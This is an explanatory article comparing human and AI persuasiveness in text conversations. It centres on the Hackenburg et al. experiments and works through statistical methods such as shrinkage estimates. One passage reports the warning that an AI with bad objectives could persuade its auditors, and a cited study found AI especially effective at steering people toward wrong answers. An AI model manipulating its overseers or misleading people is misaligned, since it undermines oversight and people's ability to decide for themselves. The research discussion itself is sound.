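# Whether any human can match AI at persuasion, by individual, issue and audience

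## What it means for a person to match an AI at persuasion

Researchers have not yet found a person who matches current AI systems at changing minds in text conversation when the length and speed of the AI's replies are not restricted. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people, including four world-champion debaters, and the highest estimate was about 4 points below the AI's on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI was also more persuasive on all ten policy issues and with nearly every group of people they studied.

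Early AI systems could not keep up with professional debaters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AI and people about equally persuasive on average, though results varied widely between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, then tested newer AI systems against much stronger human persuaders. Whether any person can match the AI is harder to establish than whether the average person can, and explaining why requires a few terms.

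### Scoring a conversation

The persuader is the person or AI system trying to change someone's mind, and the persuadee is the person they are trying to persuade.

Maria, an invented participant in an online study, reads the statement "Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre". She rates her agreement at 42 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). She then spends 15 minutes exchanging typed messages with a persuader who argues for the charge. Afterwards she rates the same statement again and scores 57.

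In the real experiments, each persuadee rated one of ten UK policy positions on three items, which were averaged into a score. They then had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes and seven turns.

Maria moved 15 points, and it is tempting to credit the persuader with all of them. But people who answer the same question twice seldom give the same number twice, and some of them would have drifted upwards whatever they had talked about. To measure the drift, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some persuadees a control conversation, which was a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Suppose persuadees who start at 42 finish such a chat at 45 on average. Then 3 of the 15 points probably have nothing to do with the argument:

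(57 − 42) − (45 − 42) = 12

The figure of 12 is an estimate of the persuasive effect, which is how much further a conversation moves persuadees towards the argued position than a neutral chat does. It is a poor estimate for Maria alone, because nobody can know what she would have scored after the neutral chat. An average over hundreds of persuadees is a good estimate, provided that the people who had the neutral chat resemble those who met a persuader.

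The software randomly assigned each persuadee a conversation partner on arrival. If persuadees had picked their own partners, more of those curious about AI might have chosen the AI, and if those people were also readier to change their minds, the AI would have looked more persuasive than it was. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups grow.

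The AI's advantage is its effect minus the human persuaders' effect. If the AI moves people 14 points and a group of humans moves them 9, the advantage is 5 points. Points are a safer unit than ratios because the control conversation's effect is subtracted from both figures, which leaves the difference between them unchanged but alters their ratio. If the control conversation had moved people 4 points further, the effects would be 10 and 5, and the AI would have gone from about one and a half times as persuasive as the humans to twice as persuasive, though neither had argued any better.

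Chance also affects every estimate, and a confidence interval indicates how much. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the whole study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. Its width depends heavily on the number of conversations. Suppose persuadees' scores scatter around their expected value by about 20 points, and the control average is known exactly. If the estimated effect is 12 points, the interval is roughly 11 to 13 for a group with 1,000 conversations and roughly 3 to 21 for one person with 20.

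Suppose the AI's effect is 14. The person's interval includes 14, so the data do not rule out that they matched the AI, but the data do not rule out an effect of 4 either. Anyone can get an interval wide enough to include the AI's effect by having few conversations, so being "not distinguishable from the AI" is weak evidence that a person matches it. Matching the AI means having a true persuasive effect at least as large as the AI's, and nobody can observe true effects directly.

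### Four questions that sound like one

Tadepalli reports that the AI systems moved people about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, and concludes that "the best AIs now out-persuade the best humans we can find". That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the 5-point gap, because a group can trail by 5 points on average and still include someone who beats the AI. These claims are easy to confuse because "Can humans match AI?" can mean at least four things.

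The question can be about the average person in a persuader class, meaning a group that researchers recruited in one way, such as elite debaters or professional canvassers. This version is the easiest to answer because the estimate uses every class member's conversations. In every class that Hackenburg and colleagues recruited, the average person was less persuasive than the AI.

The question can be about the best person who took part. One person who really matched the AI would then be enough for a yes. But the answer depends on who happened to take part, and noise makes it unreliable, because the person with the highest score in a large group is usually both good and lucky.

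The question can also be about a new person from the same class who has not taken part, which matters to a campaign that wants to recruit. Answering it requires both the class average and the between-persuader spread, which is the standard deviation of the true effects within the class (roughly, how far a typical member is from the average). If the spread is small, even the best persuaders are close to the average, so there is little point in searching for them. The class may well contain undiscovered people far above the rest if the spread is large.

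People might also be less persuasive than the AI overall but match it on one issue or with one kind of audience. The right comparison is with the AI's effect on that same issue or audience, because the AI's persuasiveness also varies by issue and audience.

The table below is invented and has four samples of twenty people each. The AI's effect is 14 points overall, and the figures are true effects with no noise. The chances assume that effects within a class follow a bell curve.

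| Sample of 20 people | Class average | Between-persuader spread | Best person in the sample | Chance that a new recruit reaches 14 | Most favourable issue: people against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform class | 8 | 1 | 10 | under 1 in a million | 8 against 13 |
| Varied class, spring | 8 | 3 | 13 | about 1 in 44 | 9 against 14 |
| Varied class, autumn | 8 | 3 | 15 | about 1 in 44 | 9 against 14 |
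| Specialists | 8 | 1 | 10 | under 1 in a million | 12 against 12 |

All four samples come from classes with the same average, 6 points behind the AI, so a researcher who compared only averages would treat them alike. In the uniform class, no one matches the AI by any definition. None of the specialists comes near 14 overall, but they do as well as the AI on one issue.

The two rows for the varied class show how a study's result can depend on who is sampled. In spring, the best of the twenty reached 13, so a researcher would have reported that nobody matched the AI. In autumn, another twenty from the same class included someone who reached 15, enough to match it. When 1 person in 44 can match the AI, a sample of twenty will include no such person nearly two times in three, and a researcher would need to test about 130 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. With real data,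 the researcher would also have to distinguish that person's ability from noise.

Linch (2026) distinguishes between the median human, the median professional and the peak human in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. The article's example of the peak is Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. Testing even a large number of debaters provides rather little evidence about Clinton, because he belongs to a different class and his medium is not text. People in that class are also hard to recruit.

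Linch places current AI only between the median human and the median professional, which seems to contradict the experiments. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch defines it very broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, mass persuasion and deception, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to results from set-ups that Linch considers contrived. The experiments measure only how far a stranger's attitude moves in one text conversation. A person could therefore match AI at persuasion in the broad sense and still do much worse than it in these experiments.

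### What the AI may do

Whether a person can match an AI also depends on how much and how fast the AI may write. In the first of the experiments, elite debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply. The unconstrained AI, which had no limits on length or speed, averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a constrained AI, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply to roughly match the debaters' pace. After coaching, debaters became as persuasive as the constrained AI.

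AI writes much faster than a person, and whether that makes a comparison unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. An AI limited in length and speed is the better opponent for finding out where the AI's edge comes from. It is mostly irrelevant to deciding whether a person or an AI should do the writing, because length and speed are part of what users get from an AI and nobody has to limit them. To test whether any human can match AI as people could actually use it, the opponent has to be the unconstrained version.

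Some of the AI now used in politics writes only short messages. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes a company called Convos, whose campaign bots open with about a sentence and a question and reply to voters within 30 seconds. Their messages are closer in length to those of the constrained AI, but they reply about three times as fast. The results for unconstrained AI therefore apply most directly where people are at a screen and willing to read several paragraphs at a time. It is unclear how much of AI's advantage would remain in a text-message thread, where the gap between AI and a gifted human texter might be much smaller.

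The figure for "the AI" is also an average. Across the experiments on attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues used six models from four companies and told them to lead with information, because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective. A person who matched the pooled figure would have matched a typical model from this set, which is easier than matching the best one, Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why it matters whether anyone can

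Campaigns already have to choose whether to use AI to contact voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number that used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 US midterms. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, decided to use AI in his campaign despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI".

If some rare people could match the AI, a candidate like Parsi could find and hire them instead of relying on AI, or learn what they do differently and train his volunteers to do the same. But at 14 minutes a conversation, one person can talk to only about four people an hour, while an AI can talk to thousands at once. These rare persuaders would be most useful when a few people's decisions matter a great deal, as with a large donor or a wavering legislator.

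If no one can match AI at persuasion, talent can no longer compensate for worse technology. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now decided by human skill could instead "hinge on access to the most powerful AI systems", so the side with the better AI might beat the side with the stronger case. Equal access would not entirely solve this, because the companies that build the systems could still decide which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system with bad objectives could persuade the people who audit it. Auditors would have some protection if they had human colleagues who could argue as well as the AI.

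All this assumes that the person being persuaded is listening. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, against $100 for traditional campaign methods. That saving is real, but hardly enough to make human campaigners uncompetitive. Tadepalli mentions a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters answered its chatbots. For a campaign in that position, a person who could match the AI would change very little, since neither could persuade the roughly 98% of voters who didn't answer.

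## Choosing strong human opponents and comparing averages

AI's lead over people at persuasion depends on which people researchers recruit. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers but 4.6 points over elite debaters. Most earlier researchers used weaker opponents, weaker AI or both, and their results ranged from a human win to a clear AI win.

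### Earlier comparisons

IBM built Project Debater, an AI system, to argue against people in formal debates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the 2021 paper about it, *An autonomous debating system*, as evidence that early AI could not match professional debaters' rhetorical performance. But Project Debater predates ChatGPT, so its results are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

Researchers testing large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, often began with single written messages, which are much easier to collect than conversations. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked eight US political consultants to write short messages for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote messages from nearly the same instructions.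 In an experiment with 4,955 Americans, GPT-4's messages moved readers about 3 points further than the consultants' when arguing for a position and about 2 points further when arguing against it.

The experts' politics probably explain much of this lead. All eight were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble finding conservative consultants who would take part, and GPT-4's lead came almost entirely from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 was 4.1 points ahead when arguing that elections are rigged and 6.3 points ahead when arguing against vaccine mandates. On the left-leaning side of each issue, GPT-4 and the experts were within 1.5 points of each other, a difference that chance could easily explain.

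Perhaps the consultants were bad at arguing for positions they rejected. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the consultants had put less effort into the right-leaning messages and found that those messages were just as long, but length is a crude measure of effort. The format may also have been unfamiliar. Consultants may normally work in groups and spend weeks or months on their material, but here they had to write a message of 8 to 12 sentences. Republican consultants with more time might have matched GPT-4 on both sides.

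A written message also can't respond to objections. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people held short debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents, both human and AI, received demographic details about the person they were debating. GPT-4 did best when it had these details. Excluding cases where AI and humans were equally persuasive, it was then more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

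Without the personal details, GPT-4 had only a small lead over human opponents. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports 21% higher odds, which chance could explain. The study also does not establish that the details made GPT-4 more persuasive, because the difference between GPT-4 with them and GPT-4 without them was not statistically significant. The journal article originally reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the result in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error.

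The people in these debates had no financial reason to be persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier work for this. Its experiment offered online workers rewards for steering quiz takers towards either the right or the wrong answer, and offered quiz takers rewards for being right. Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader wanted 59.9% of the time with a human persuader and 67.5% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's lead was about 3 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and about 10 for the wrong one.

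Even with the rewards, the human persuaders do not seem to have argued much, and an AI can beat such opponents without being exceptional. They typed an average of 14 words per question, while Claude produced 70 despite instructions to be brief. In one published chat, a quiz taker asks whether New Zealand is southeast of Australia, and the human persuader answers "new Zealand sounds better".

The gap between AI and human persuaders also depended on which AI was tested and how long the quiz was. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues tested a second model, DeepSeek v3, and compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment. On the question types used in both experiments, quiz takers went along with DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and with people 59.3%, a difference that was not significant. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders on the first question, but its lead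 shrank by about a point with each further question. A quiz of five questions instead of ten would probably have shown a larger gap.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies, including the debates and the first quiz experiment. Because the studies used different scales, they converted each result into a common unit, Hedges' g, which is roughly:

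g = (AI average − human average) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favor. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a lead of 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead. This suggests little difference on average, but the 12 estimates varied widely, and about 76% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce (the I² statistic).

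This is unsurprising, because five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025, and seven came from single messages instead of conversations. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the format and the subject explained the variation between estimates. Together, the three explained most of it, but they warn that 12 estimates are too few to trust such a result. They did not record how skilled or well paid the human persuaders were, so their analysis can't show how much the answer would have changed with stronger opponents.

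### How the contest worked

Hackenburg and colleagues designed a harder test for recent AI. Study 1 compared it with two classes of laypeople and with elite debaters, and Study 3 compared it with professional canvassers. Both studies used the same procedure and the same ten statements about UK policy.

Each statement combined a policy with one of its drawbacks. One was that the UK should keep the monarchy, even if this costs taxpayers money and leaves an unelected head of state. Others supported admitting more immigrants, legalising physician-assisted suicide, banning social media for under-16s, raising the state pension age and backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. Persuaders always had to increase agreement with the statement. The list includes causes from both left and right, which partly avoids the problem with the Democratic consultants, but individual persuaders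 must still have argued for some positions they didn't hold.

Persuadees came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They could join only during set four-hour periods, when human persuaders were also online. The software randomly assigned each persuadee a partner, and the two exchanged messages for 2 to 10 turns. The persuadee could leave after the second turn.

Nobody told persuadees whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers didn't ask them to guess either, because many persuadees came back to discuss other issues and asking could have affected those later conversations.

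Live matching creates a problem that studies of written messages don't have, because an AI is always available but a human persuader has to finish one conversation before starting another. Persuadees assigned to a human therefore waited longer and were less likely to get a partner. If impatient people gave up, those who remained might have been easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that neither the longer wait nor the missed matches altered AI's advantage.

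The six AI models in the attitude experiments were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Grok 4.20 from xAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. All six were instructed to lead with information. Studies 1 and 3 used only the unconstrained AI.

To estimate each class's persuasive effect, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the conversations. In words, it is:

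final score = starting score + issue + persuader class + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual persuadee + noise

The model estimates weights for the starting score and the number of earlier conversations. The class term is the persuasive effect after adjusting for the other terms in the equation.

The term for the individual persuader keeps the class averages from appearing more precise than they are. A class's thousand conversations come from a limited number of people, so they are not a thousand independent tests of that class. This matters most for the canvassers, because just 19 people held all 975 of their conversations, about 51 each. One exceptionally good or bad canvasser could have shifted the class average noticeably.

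### Recruiting the persuaders

The weakest class was random laypeople, 132 Prolific workers chosen to be representative of the UK. They earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top 10%, and had no time to prepare. Hackenburg and colleagues copied these terms from the quiz study, so this class is the most comparable to earlier work.

A random sample contains mostly average persuaders, and the researchers wanted to know whether some ordinary people are much better. They had reason to look because, in forecasting tournaments, a few amateurs known as superforecasters consistently make better predictions than their peers. Before Study 1, the researchers ran an equivalent tournament for persuasion.

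The tournament had 1,154 entrants, again Prolific workers representative of the UK, and ran for four elimination rounds over three weeks. Entrants did the same task on the same platform that Study 1 later used, with a separate pool of 2,634 persuadees. After each round, the researchers estimated how persuasive each entrant was and let the most persuasive continue. They invited roughly the top 10% to Study 1, where 87 took part as selected laypeople.

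The tournament had 9,475 conversations, or about eight per entrant, which is a small number for judging anyone's skill. Some people must have progressed because they happened to meet persuadees who were about to change their minds anyway. Study 1 retested the survivors in new conversations, so good luck in the tournament doesn't inflate their Study 1 results.

Elite debaters should be better still, if competitive debating teaches people to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They included 4 world champions and 11 continental champions, and had competed for nearly nine years on average. The debaters voted on which policy statements to use, choosing those they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group then had to argue for the same statements.

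Debating judges score arguments, but a campaign needs to persuade people who may not care how good an argument is. The 19 professional canvassers, from a UK fundraising firm, had more experience of this than the debaters. A typical canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations with the public on behalf of various causes.

Money gave most of these people a reason to try. The selected laypeople, the debaters and the canvassers each competed within their own class for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Selected laypeople and debaters could also earn a bonus for every conversation:

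bonus = £15 × (persuader's effectiveness ÷ AI's effectiveness)

Someone as persuasive as the AI would therefore have earned about £15 a conversation. Selected laypeople averaged about £8 and debaters about £8.50, roughly what someone a little over half as persuasive as the AI would earn under the formula. The canvassers had no such bonus, but they earned £140 an hour, compared with £30 for the debaters.

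### How each class did

The table uses Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates for Studies 1 and 3, in points on the 0 to 100 scale. Brackets after an estimate show its 95% confidence interval.

| Class | People (conversations) | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 (1,108) | £12 | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
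| Selected laypeople | 87 (993) | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 (1,030) | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 (975) | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The last two columns add up to about 12.9 points for the AI in every row. The debaters moved people 3.6 points further than random laypeople did, but 4.6 points less than the AI did. The AI is still 3 points ahead at the lower end of the debaters' interval, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

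These gaps all use the AI's average across Studies 1 to 3. Comparing the debaters with the AI in Study 1 alone, so that both sides talked to persuadees from the same study, puts the debaters 6.0 points behind instead of 4.6. The canvassers' gap of 5.9 points would probably shrink in a comparison within their own study, Study 3, because the AI did worse there than in Studies 1 and 2, where it averaged 13.9 points. It is therefore unclear whether the debaters or the canvassers came closer to the AI.

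Selected laypeople, the best tenth of more than a thousand people, did 2.5 points better than random laypeople. This gain is surprisingly small, and part of it may have nothing to do with talent, because selected laypeople also had twice the hourly pay, much larger prizes, advance notice and practice. Giving the random group the same conditions would have shown the effect of selection alone. Since the 2.5 points include the effects of both selection and better conditions, skill may not vary much among ordinary people.

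Perhaps more surprisingly, the debaters were only 1.1 points ahead of the selected laypeople, and both estimates are uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero. The debaters had years of experience competing at the highest level, three weeks' notice and a say in the choice of issues, but these advantages may have made them little more persuasive than online workers selected through a tournament. One possible reason is that debaters learn to win over judges in timed speeches against an opponent, and persuading a stranger by text, with no opponent to rebut, may call for different skills.

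Something similar could explain why the canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople despite earning nearly six times as much per hour. They had no live practice on the platform, no paid research and no say in the issues. Their experience was in raising money for charities, presumably much of it by talking rather than typing. Their result is good evidence of how experienced canvassers perform when a campaign moves them to text chat on political issues, but it doesn't show that canvassing skill makes little difference in their usual work.

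### Was the contest fair?

The design favoured the humans in several ways, especially the debaters, who picked the issues and knew them three weeks in advance. Their choices may have suited the AI too, since an AI can also find plenty of evidence on the issues where a debater can. The AI's figure is an average over several models, whereas a campaign could use just the best one.

Human persuaders often had several conversations in a row, so fatigue could have made them less persuasive in later ones, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no such decline.

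The AI had a less obvious advantage, because its instructions came from earlier experiments that had measured which strategies change people's attitudes most. The human persuaders had no such feedback. The debaters did not learn from their practice conversations how far they had moved anyone, and the selected laypeople knew only whether they had reached the next round. A debater could have spent eight hours preparing an ineffective approach without finding out. When the researchers later gave debaters this kind of feedback in a coaching study, the gap with the AI narrowed but did not close.

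The rules of the chat also worked against the humans. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep out AI-written text. Human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message during their own turn. Ordinary messaging apps let people paste text and type while they wait, and a campaign worker who answers the same objection many times a day has good reason to save a good answer and reuse it.

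At the debaters' pace of 54 words in about 95 seconds, a reply as long as the AI's average of 294 words would take roughly eight and a half minutes of a 14-minute conversation. A debater with prepared paragraphs could have pasted one in seconds.

Pasting might not have helped as much as this implies, because a prepared paragraph can't respond to what the person being persuaded has just said. But the ban made it much harder for debaters to use their eight hours of research, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it may have slowed them down. The researchers could have let debaters write paragraphs under supervision beforehand and paste only those, which would have kept out AI text and given people a better chance to compete on length. The results show that the AI beats people who write everything live, but not how it would do against people with prepared text.

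Keeping the persuader's identity secret could also have helped the AI if people distrust arguments they know came from a machine, but there is not much evidence that they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A more serious limitation is that every human persuader was a stranger. A doctor or a friend starts with trust that these debaters lacked, and the researchers accept that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows.

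Dropout can also bias the comparison by undoing random assignment. In each study, about 5% of persuadees who had a partner left before giving a final score. The dropout rate did not depend on the type of partner in Study 3, but in Study 1 persuadees were more likely to leave human conversations than AI or control ones. If those who left human conversations were mostly people the human had begun to convince, the remaining scores would make the human persuaders look less persuasive than they were.

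Researchers can't know what the missing scores would have been, but they can use a method called Lee bounds to see how much difference those scores could make. The method assumes that anyone who would stay with the partner that more people left would also stay with the other one. The researcher then removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share of their original participants. Removing the highest scorers gives the lowest plausible average for that group, and removing the lowest scorers gives the highest.

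In an invented example, 97% of persuadees finish their conversation with the AI and 94% finish theirs with a human. The AI group has kept about 3% too many people, so the researcher removes its top 3% of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, this lowers the AI's average by about 1.4 points. A lead of 4.6 points would shrink to about 3.2.

When Hackenburg and colleagues applied this method to their own data, the AI stayed ahead even under the least favourable assumption. Uneven dropout may have made its lead look somewhat larger or smaller, but can't explain all of it.

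## Estimating how persuasive each person is

The experiments provide much less evidence about any one persuader than about a whole class. Each class average comes from about a thousand conversations, but in Study 1 and the later coaching study (Study 2) a typical person held only about 8 to 25. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated each person's persuasiveness by starting from the class average and giving that person's own results very little weight. That weight depends on the spread between persuaders (τ), which is also the hardest number to estimate.

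### Why a raw average misleads

Suppose a layperson named Daniel has eight conversations. After subtracting the drift measured in control conversations, his persuadees move by 35, −5, 0, 12, 3, 60, −10 and 1 points. His average is 12, well above the elite debaters' 8.3. Without the persuadee who moved 60 points, his average would be about 5, close to that of random laypeople.

Eight conversations are too few to tell whether Daniel found the right argument for this persuadee, or whether the persuadee misread the question the first time or was about to change their mind anyway.

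The trouble is that persuadees differ from one another far more than persuaders do. Let σ be the scatter in persuadees' final scores that their starting scores and the issue don't explain, and let n be the number of conversations a person held. The typical chance error in that person's average is then:

chance error = σ ÷ √n

The examples below assume that σ is 20 points. The estimated effect of a debater with 18 conversations then has a chance error of 20 ÷ √18, or about 4.7 points, which is more than half of the debaters' average effect.

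Errors of this size could easily make an ordinary debater look exceptional. Suppose all 56 elite debaters were equally persuasive, each with a true effect of exactly 8.3 points. The luckiest debater's measured effect would typically be about 19 points and the unluckiest's about −2. Around six would appear to beat the AI, whose effect in Studies 1 and 2 was 13.9 points.

There were more random laypeople, and each had only about eight conversations, so their averages include more extreme values by chance. If all 132 had a true effect of 4.7, the highest average among them would typically be about 23. Ranking people by raw average could therefore easily put someone from the weakest class at the top.

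### The model, term by term

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated individual effects with the same kind of model that gave them the class averages. Statisticians call it a linear mixed-effects model, and in symbols it is:

y = a + b·x + issue + class + c·k + u + v + e

Here y is the persuadee's final score and x is their starting score. The constant a sets the general level of final scores, and b measures how much the final score tends to rise with each extra point of starting score. Estimating b is better than subtracting x from y, because someone who starts at 95 can't rise by more than 5 points, and people who give extreme ratings tend to give less extreme ones next time.

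The issue term has ten possible values, one for each policy statement. It keeps a persuader from being rated lower because they happened to get several statements on which few people would shift their views. The class term gives each class's persuasive effect and is zero for control conversations.

The variable k is the number of conversations the persuadee has already had. Someone on their fourth conversation may react differently from a newcomer, and c measures how much each earlier conversation changes the final score.

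The persuader's term, u, is how far this person's effect lies above or below their class average. The persuadee's term, v, is how much higher or lower than expected the persuadee tends to finish, whoever they talk to. The model can separate u from v because each persuader met many persuadees and many persuadees met more than one persuader. The last term, e, is the remaining noise.

Maria, the invented persuadee from earlier, started at 42 and finished at 57. Suppose her starting score, the issue and her earlier conversations predict a final score of 45 after a neutral chat. If she talked to an elite debater, the class term adds 8.3. If this debater is slightly better than average, u might add 0.2, and if Maria is slightly easier to persuade than average, v might add 1.5. The prediction is then 55, and the remaining 2 points are noise.

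The model is called "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. Issue and class are fixed effects, so the model estimates each value separately and assumes nothing about how the values relate to one another. The terms u and v are random effects. The model assumes that the values of u follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the curve's standard deviation, τ, from the data.

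This model gives each persuader a single value of u, which applies to every issue and every persuadee. A debater who was very persuasive with pensioners but not at all persuasive with students would get a middling score.

It is unclear how much is lost by ignoring such matches. Demographic matches may not matter much. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) found no reliable benefit across eight experiments when the two people shared characteristics such as age, gender or race. Other matches, such as shared political views, might matter more.

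### How much credit a good score earns

To estimate u for a particular person, the model has to decide how much of their unusual result to believe. Ignoring the smaller adjustments, it multiplies the person's raw distance from the class average by a weight:

weight = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

credited distance = weight × raw distance from the class average

Raw averages differ between people partly because their true effects differ, which contributes a variance of τ², and partly because of luck, which contributes a variance of σ²/n. The weight is the share of the total variance that comes from true differences. If luck accounts for 90% of the variance, a person whose average is 10 points above the rest should expect to be about 1 point above them in a new set of conversations.

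Statisticians call this shrinkage and the result a shrunken estimate. It is also called empirical Bayes, because it combines each person's data with a prior expectation about people in their class, and estimates that expectation from the data too.

Take a debater with 18 conversations whose raw average is 10 points above the class average. If τ is 0.7, the value that Hackenburg and colleagues used for elite debaters, and σ is again assumed to be 20, the weight is:

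0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 20²/18) = 0.49 ÷ 22.7 ≈ 0.02

The debater is credited with about 0.2 of the 10 points. Their raw average was 18.3, but their shrunken estimate is about 8.5, almost the same as everyone else's. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed σ, since lowering it to 15 would raise the credit only to about 0.4 points.

The spread seems to be larger among selected laypeople, the survivors of the persuasion tournament. Hackenburg and colleagues put the chance that a new person from this class would exceed the AI at 0.09%. On a bell curve with an average of 7.2, that chance implies a τ of about 2.1. For a selected layperson with 11 conversations, the weight is:

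2.1² ÷ (2.1² + 20²/11) = 4.41 ÷ 40.8 ≈ 0.11

A raw lead of 10 points now becomes an estimated lead of about 1.1. This person has fewer conversations than the debater but keeps five times as much of the raw lead, because a high score is more believable in a class where people really differ in persuasiveness.

The table shows the formula's result for every class, again assuming σ is 20. The coached debaters are the 43 elite debaters who came back for Study 2.

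| Class | Conversations per person | Chance error in a person's average | Credit for a 10-point lead if τ = 0.7 | Credit for a 10-point lead if τ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8 | 6.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Selected laypeople | 11 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Elite debaters | 18 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Coached debaters | 25 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 51 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

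Even for the canvassers, who had by far the most conversations each, the estimate retains well under half of an observed 10-point lead. A person would need σ²/τ² conversations for it to retain half. If τ is 2.1, that is about 90 conversations, or some 21 hours at 14 minutes each. If τ is 0.7, it is more than 800, or about 190 hours.

The £1,000 first prizes for selected laypeople, debaters and canvassers therefore probably went largely to whoever was lucky. The prizes could still work as an incentive, because competitors could hope to win by trying harder.

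### What shrinkage can hide

A shrunken estimate is a best guess, and the true effect may differ from it considerably. The selected layperson with a raw lead of 10 points has a shrunken estimate of about 8.3 (the class average of 7.2 plus 1.1). If the assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that their true effect is between about 4.4 and 12.2. It could be below the class average or far above any estimate in their class.

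Shrunken estimates are also closer together than the true effects. With a τ of 2.1 and 11 conversations each, the shrunken estimates for selected laypeople would have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, a third of the true spread. A chart of these estimates could make selected laypeople look nearly interchangeable. The highest shrunken estimate in a class is therefore usually lower than the true effect of the class's best member.

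Hackenburg and colleagues also refitted the model with persuaders as fixed effects, which gives unshrunken estimates. Each person's estimate keeps its full distance from the average, however the rest of their class performed. The debater in the example would get 18.3 instead of 8.5.

The shrunken estimates are much better for predicting how most people would do in new conversations. If τ is 0.7, the unshrunken estimate for a debater would typically be off by nearly 5 points and the shrunken one by about 0.7. Even if τ is really 2.1 and the researchers wrongly use 0.7, the shrunken estimate would typically be off by only about 2 points.

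But shrinkage distorts the estimates of outliers most, and they are the people we are looking for. Suppose one debater has a true effect 10 points above the class average, and the other 55 are close to it. After 18 conversations, this debater would probably have a raw lead of around 10 points, but with a τ of 0.7 the model would estimate their lead at 0.2. The model assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, and on a curve that narrow a true lead of 10 points is practically impossible, so it attributes nearly all of the raw lead to luck.

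In this invented case, the unshrunken estimate would be about right. But several lucky people would have similar scores, and only more conversations could distinguish the real outlier from them. It was therefore sensible to look at both kinds of estimate, since shrunken estimates can miss a rare talent and unshrunken ones make some lucky people look talented.

### When the estimated spread is zero

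When Hackenburg and colleagues fitted the model to elite debaters alone, they estimated τ to be exactly zero. Taken literally, this means that all 56 debaters, from the semifinalists to the world champions, were equally persuasive, which is hard to believe. The data are also consistent with some differences between them.

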